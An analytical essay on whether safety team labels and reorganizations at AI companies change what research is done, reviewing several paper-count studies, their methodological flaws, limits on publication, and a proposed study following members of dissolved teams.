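Most safety headcounts rely on team names, so they change when a company reorganizes. Intelligibberish cites the closure of OpenAI's seven-person Mission Alignment team as evidence of how little the company invests in safety. OpenAI reassigned all seven people, but a count by team name would fall by seven whether they kept doing similar work or moved to product marketing.

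The dispute over Preparedness could have a larger effect on OpenAI's total. Someone who relied on the Financial Times report that Constantin summarized would have removed the whole team, while someone who accepted the company's denial would have removed nobody.

Counting safety staff by reporting line can also mislead. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the company's July merger of safety and research. After the merger, a broad count could include everyone under the shared vice president, while a strict count could include only people with "safety" in their titles. The total could therefore rise or fall without anyone starting or stopping a project.

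When Google moved its AI responsibility team in the reorganization, a count of Google DeepMind's safety staff could similarly have fallen by about 90 without changing the count for Google as a whole. To find out whether the company had reduced its testing for biological and chemical weapons, someone would have to ask those people what they worked on after the move.

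## Whether labels change what gets researched

When Google moved its AI responsibility team out of DeepMind, the staff feared losing access to Gemini's developers, as Blueprint for Free Speech reported, while Google expected the team to gain influence. Both sides assumed that a team's place in the company affects its work. The same assumption lies behind most arguments over safety labels, and it amounts to a causal claim with three steps:

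1. The label on a problem decides which team owns it.
2. The team's managers decide how much staff time and computing power the problem gets, and whether anyone may publish the results.
3. Researchers follow, and work on the problems their managers support.

For example, if trust and safety staff are responsible for how a chatbot answers users in a mental health crisis, they will probably write rules and build classifiers. Alignment researchers would be more likely to study how training causes bad answers, and to publish papers. What the company learns about the harm would depend on which team works on it.

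Managers can restrict research. OpenAI's managers reportedly refused the Superalignment team's requests for compute, and Google's managers would not let the company's researchers put their names on Gebru's paper. But neither case shows that a different label would have changed the decision.

Commercial incentives could also explain why labels and research are correlated. A company whose customers want a chatbot that follows instructions will pay for that work under any name, and "alignment" may be the most attractive one. Or labels may only describe work researchers have already chosen. Someone who has studied the inner workings of language models for years will probably continue after a manager relabels the project.

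These explanations predict different outcomes when a company changes a label while its customers and staff stay the same. If labels drive research, research topics should change soon after the label does. If commercial incentives drive research, topics should change only when the market does. If labels only describe research, the research should change first and the label later. Such cases are rare, and most studies of company research count papers instead.

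### Eighty papers from three companies

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) identified 80 technical papers, published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They assigned each paper to one research approach, then asked whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful.

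| Approach | Papers | Expected benefit to the company's products |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Large, because models become much more helpful |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Indirect, because developers can improve what they understand |
| Robustness (coping with unusual inputs) | 10 | Customers can use models where more is at stake |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Tests may show how to make models more capable |
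| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Possibly negative, if limits make AI agents less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 | Large, because customers can rely on the answers |
| Safety by design | 2 | Unlikely for current and near-future models |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Small, apart from allowing a wider range of uses |
| Model organisms (simple models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Small, because the models are far from the state of the art |
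| Multi-agent safety (risks when AI systems interact) | 0 | Some, because AI agents will have to work together |

Methods for controlling AI systems that may be misaligned also had no papers.

The four largest approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers, and all four have some commercial use. This fits the view that commercial incentives shape research, but honesty had only three papers even though it would be very useful to customers. Delaney and colleagues also assessed the incentives by argument when they already knew the counts, so they could have found a commercial reason for almost any popular approach.

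The other two incentives can discourage research however it is labeled. A company that builds a deceptive model to study deception creates evidence that it knew about the danger. If one of its products later deceives someone and causes serious harm, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent. Such research might also persuade governments to regulate. In multi-agent safety, nobody may know whose system to blame for an accident, so preventing one does little to protect any single company's reputation.

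Interpretability research is harder to explain by commercial incentives. Anthropic produced roughly two-thirds of the interpretability papers, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell similar products. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may account for the difference. If so, the founders' interests could explain both why Anthropic does this research and why it calls the work safety research.

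But the count probably exaggerates Anthropic's lead. Replying to *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a post named after the institute that published the study, Arthur Conmy, who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability work well, said the data missed about half of what the company's interpretability team had produced in the period. He also found two papers on other subjects labeled as interpretability. Delaney answered that a language model had suggested those two labels and that the final dataset had different ones. He accepted that the search had missed papers, because it found only those linked from a company's website or with certain words in their titles.

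The companies' own labels affected the count too. Delaney and colleagues included Anthropic's "Circuit Updates" because Anthropic called them papers on its website. Google DeepMind had posts of a comparable standard, according to Conmy, but the study left them out because the company didn't call them papers. The study's first version also missed some relevant papers because of an error in its code.

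The study's count of zero for multi-agent safety is also misleading. Google DeepMind had a team called Game Theory and Multi-Agent, whose researchers had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for how well AI agents cooperate. The team did not describe its work in terms of safety, and a title like "Melting Pot 2.0" contains none of the study's search terms. The research existed without the label, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that labels change what gets researched. Searching by label is also a poor way to test that claim, because it misses research like this.

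### Research on models before and after release

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies with six American universities. From 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, they identified 1,178 on safety and reliability, of which 383 were from companies and 795 from universities. They used keywords to find candidates and a language model to sort them into eight categories. They split credit for joint papers by author, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

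Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing and evaluation, which mostly deal with models before release. Two language models estimated that only about 15 to 35 percent of the testing papers had much to do with deployed systems. Company research on bias had declined, and the researchers write that the subject now gets attention only from universities.

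They also searched titles and abstracts for eight areas where released models could do harm, such as medicine, finance and misinformation. These areas accounted for 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. On misinformation, universities had 53 papers and companies had 8, although universities published only a little over twice as many papers overall. On accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, universities had 28 and companies had 24, so accuracy made up about twice as large a share of company research as of university research. This is consistent with commercial incentives, since customers complain about invented facts.

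Commercial incentives explain the overall neglect less well, because universities don't sell chatbots and still devoted only 6 percent of their papers to these areas. University researchers may lack the data, since a company can see how millions of people use its model, while a university may have to rely on press reports or a limited set of released conversations. So the two similar percentages may have different causes.

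Some of the apparent neglect comes from how the study sorted papers. Its category for risks after release included sycophancy and persuasiveness, but each paper could have only one category, and the language model put several papers on those subjects under alignment or elsewhere. Strauss and colleagues noticed this and counted the behavioral papers separately, finding 6 from companies and 16 from universities. They also left out system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, which often contain safety tests.

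Their citation totals omit the InstructGPT paper's roughly 13,000 citations, because the data include only an earlier version with no citations. Adding them would raise OpenAI's recorded total for all its papers, 17,709, by almost three-quarters.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern to commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, a focus on catastrophes that models might cause by acting on their own. They do not measure the two causes separately, but subjects where the causes conflict offer some evidence. Among 80 papers, Delaney and colleagues found only 3 on power-seeking, which is central to arguments about existential risk but has little commercial value. They found 31 on human feedback, work that customers wanted. This suggests that commercial incentives better explain which projects grew, though concern about existential risk may still explain why some of them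 began.

Industry also influences research outside safety. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) summarizes several studies in which AI research concentrated on fewer tasks and methods, especially when industry was involved. Safety labels can't have caused that general trend. They could still influence choices within safety research, but a study of safety teams would need to allow for the trend.

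### Why Anthropic's safety share seemed to fall

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (January 2026) estimated how the share of safety research at three companies changed over time. A language model read the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, and estimated the probability that each item was about safety. Anthropic's share fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose. Finke concluded that someone who judged these two companies only by their current output might rank them equally.

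The OpenAI and Anthropic collections consisted of blog posts, which are partly announcements, and OpenAI seemed to set a higher bar for publishing one than Anthropic did. Google DeepMind's collection was an index of papers, including work that would never get a prominent blog post. The index began only in 2023, while OpenAI's posts went back to 2016. Finke acknowledged that counting all these items equally was the biggest fault of the analysis.

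Moving papers between websites can also change the measured share of safety research. Suppose a company publishes ten safety papers and ten others each year on its main research page. If it starts putting five of the safety papers on a separate blog instead, the safety share on the main page falls from 50 to 33 percent, though the research is the same. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. A reader pointed out that many of its safety posts appear only on its alignment blog, which Finke had not included but planned to add in a second version.

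Another reader of Finke's post objected to the denominator, which is all the research a company publishes. Companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so outsiders can't compare it with safety research. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science research, which lowers its safety share but doesn't show how it divides its chatbot work between safety and capabilities.

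Anthropic's decline could still be real. Finke's alternative explanation was that the people who build products such as Claude Code had become more vocal, so safety's share of the posts fell but its share of the work did not. The three companies' confidence intervals also overlapped or nearly did, even at the fairly loose 90 percent level. The result is weak evidence for ranking the companies, and even weaker evidence about whether a label changed anyone's research.

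### Who writes papers with whom

Conference papers are easier to compare than company websites because reviewers hold them to roughly similar standards. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They reported that 83.1 percent of collaborations were either within safety or within ethics. Companies that put safety and ethics in separate teams could contribute to this division, as could universities that teach the subjects in different departments.

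Part of the 83.1 percent comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, including the papers they wrote together, so two people who wrote all their papers with each other would always receive the same classification. Some co-authors' classifications would therefore match even if nobody avoided working with the other side.

The people in the study are also less divided than that figure suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had papers on both safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe the collaborations within each side as between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. But someone with only safety papers can't have written one with someone who has only ethics papers, because the joint paper would be on both records. The collaborations across the divide must therefore involve people with mixed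 records, whom the calculation apparently assigned to one side.

According to the abstract, 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between safety and ethics, but the results table gives this figure for authors, not papers. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two sides and found that 88.1 percent of these chains passed through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 86.4 percent. Nearly all of the concentration would therefore exist even without a division between safety and ethics, because a few prolific people hold most large networks together.

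A better measure of separation is how many people are connected by a short chain. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were assigned at random. The gap is real but moderate. The study can't show whether labels caused it, because it doesn't record which team each author belonged to or what happened when a company reorganized.

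### Eight safety papers that mention race

*Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, covers more papers, including those on neither safety nor ethics. The study used language models to read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of accepted papers, while ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 percent.

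These numbers are relevant to the complaint that safety research takes attention away from present harms. As the conferences almost tripled in size, ethics papers kept a steady share and rose from 318 to 1,213 a year. Safety research did not grow by reducing the share of ethics papers, although ethics research might have grown faster without it. The totals also don't show what happened inside companies.

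Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race. Six of those mentioned it only as an attribute in a dataset, and none made it the central topic. Silva and Oduro argue that the field treats catastrophe as a safety issue but harm to Black people as mere bias.

They admit that finding research on race under ethics is "partly true by construction", because they adopted the narrow meaning of safety found in companies' frameworks, which covers alignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Under their rules, a paper on social bias in language models belongs to ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models. They chose this definition to find out what falls outside the meaning of safety that now guides companies and governments.

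They offer three checks that they say don't depend on how they labeled the papers. One is how often safety papers mention race at all, but this does depend on the labels, since the definitions decide which papers are safety papers. The other two are stronger:

- **Vocabulary:** the models found 254 papers focused on race, and only 3 of them described the racial harm even partly in safety terms.
- **Place of publication:** 55 percent of those 254 papers appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5 percent of all the papers in the study.

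The vocabulary result also covers research on harm that safety measures cause. In several papers, researchers found that filters for toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English. A company might consider such a filter part of its safety system, but the researchers described the harm as an ethics problem. The label could matter if the engineers who maintain the filter read only safety papers, though the study doesn't test whether they do.

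How a study defines "AI safety research" has a large effect on its numbers, because different definitions can select rather different sets of papers. Silva and Oduro compared their results with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers that appear in both studies. The two studies agreed on 81 percent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but on only 27 percent of those they called safety. Silva and Oduro put most of the remaining 73 percent in categories for reliability or general machine learning. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built their collection differently, partly by adding safety papers from a list of 35 labs.

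Even under the narrow definition, few papers at these conferences dealt directly with catastrophe. Control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk together accounted for 28 papers, or 1.3 percent of safety research. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72 percent. If the label "safety" led researchers to study the dangers they say the field exists to address, one would expect more than 28 papers on them.

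Convenience may explain the pattern better. About 94 percent of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, and researchers can test jailbreaks or study a model's internals without waiting for a dangerous system to exist. But *Whose Safety?* excludes system cards and company websites, where companies often report tests for dangerous capabilities, so it is more reliable evidence of what conferences accept than of what safety teams do.

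### Research that stays inside the company

Counts of published papers are hard to interpret because companies limit what researchers may publish. If a label affects whether managers let researchers publish, a new label could change what outsiders see without changing what anyone studies. For example, a team that moves from a research division to a product division might run the same tests but stop writing papers about them. The count of papers would fall even though the research had continued.

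Delaney and colleagues note that companies may keep safety research private because it can help competitors or foreign governments, or because some staff may not want to write a paper. Research on robustness to attacks is especially likely to stay private, since publishing it could help attackers. Their count of ten robustness papers may therefore be a worse guide to the amount of work done than their count of nineteen on interpretability, which is safer to publish.

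Strauss and colleagues found that published research on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a press report that the company may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons, and note that it had also taken on the Gemini product. Safety researchers there also told Finke that getting permission to publish had become harder. But publications also fell at three of the universities, which have no comparable product to protect. Some of the decline may come from the database or from a change in what people were working on.

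Secrecy can make safety look like a larger or smaller share of a company's research than it is, depending on why the company keeps work secret. The share will look too large if the company hides research that improves its models, and too small if it hides defenses against attack or findings that could help someone sue it. Researchers can't correct for both errors with a single adjustment.

Outside reviewers could fill some of the gaps, but companies may also limit what those reviewers publish. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over the findings of reviewers working inside the companies until at least October 5, 2026. The information came from two people who knew about the talks. Both companies had recently promised reviewers independence, but they feared leaks of trade secrets.

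Anthropic replied that reviewers it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. With new firms, it keeps the right to check and approve what they write until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports and said that it usually removes secret details. Reviewers can tell readers when OpenAI has made large cuts.

Interviews with staff have a similar problem. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a protest at Google DeepMind in London over contracts that forbid employees to disparage the company. Dozens of employees joined a discussion of the clause, which many had signed as a condition of employment. One said its purpose was "to basically intimidate people", even if Google could not enforce it. Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees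 and has changed new employees' contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

Non-disparagement clauses are different from rules about which papers may be published, but they matter here because former staff are among the few people who could say that a reorganization ended their research. If these clauses keep unhappy former staff silent, interviews will make reorganizations look less harmful than they were.

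### Following the members of a dissolved team

A more direct test would follow people instead of counting a company's papers. It could work like this:

1. List everyone who belonged to a safety team when the company dissolved it, including those who then left.
2. Collect their papers, posts and code from the two years before and the two years after. Allow for delay, since papers that appear soon after the closure mostly report earlier work.
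3. Remove names, dates and team labels, and have several readers classify each piece by the problem it addresses.
4. Do the same for similar researchers at the same company whose team kept its label.

Suppose that before the closure, 60 percent of each group's work was about supervising advanced models. Afterwards, the share falls to 30 percent for the dissolved team and 50 percent for the comparison group. Something that affected the whole company, such as a change in the market, probably explains the comparison group's 10-point fall. The dissolved team's share fell by 20 points more, which is an estimate of the closure's effect.

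The comparison would not completely remove the influence of commercial incentives, because companies don't choose teams to dissolve at random. Managers might close a team because they have already lost interest in its subject. One sign of this would be that the team spent a shrinking share of its time on that subject before the closure. If the researchers had already moved on, the reorganization would not have caused the change in their work.

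Dissolving a team may also give its members a new boss, a smaller budget and different colleagues, any of which could affect their research. The best test of the label's effect would be a team that got a new name and kept everything else. Google's transfer of its responsibility team falls between a dissolution and a simple renaming, because the staff moved together but into a different division.

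OpenAI's Superalignment team is an obvious candidate for a study, because more than two years of later work now exist and many members had done alignment research at the company before the team began. The study could check a statement by roon, an OpenAI employee, that the team's research continued. But the team was so small that one or two prolific researchers could determine the result.

Researchers who leave a company would be especially informative. If they keep working on the same problem at a university or another company, they are following their own interests more than an employer's label. If those who stay change subject and those who leave do not, the employer probably caused the change, though the people most committed to their subject may also be the most likely to leave.

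*Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) covers a different move, from universities to companies, but gives some idea of what to expect. Many of the researchers interviewed said that the type of research they did had not fundamentally changed when they joined industry, though those at start-ups said that their goals had become more practical. This is evidence against the idea that researchers simply adopt their employer's priorities. However, unlike someone whose team closes, these researchers had chosen their new employers, and presumably preferred ones that would let them continue their work.

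Later work left the question open. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) cites research on innovation suggesting that working in industry affects a researcher's direction, but says there was still no concrete evidence of how industry's growing presence would affect AI research. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) studied the movement of AI researchers from universities to companies. It found that those in industry published less and received twice as many citations on average. It then asked whether things would have been different if the people who moved had stayed. A study of a dissolved team also has to estimate what would have happened otherwise, so it needs a comparison group.

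A study of papers alone would also miss the projects that managers refused. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work in companies, using methods such as interviews, surveys, workshops and ethnography. Similar methods could show which projects team members proposed before and after a closure, which ones their managers approved, and which they stopped proposing. An outside researcher would need the company's permission to see the proposals, or former employees who felt free to describe them.
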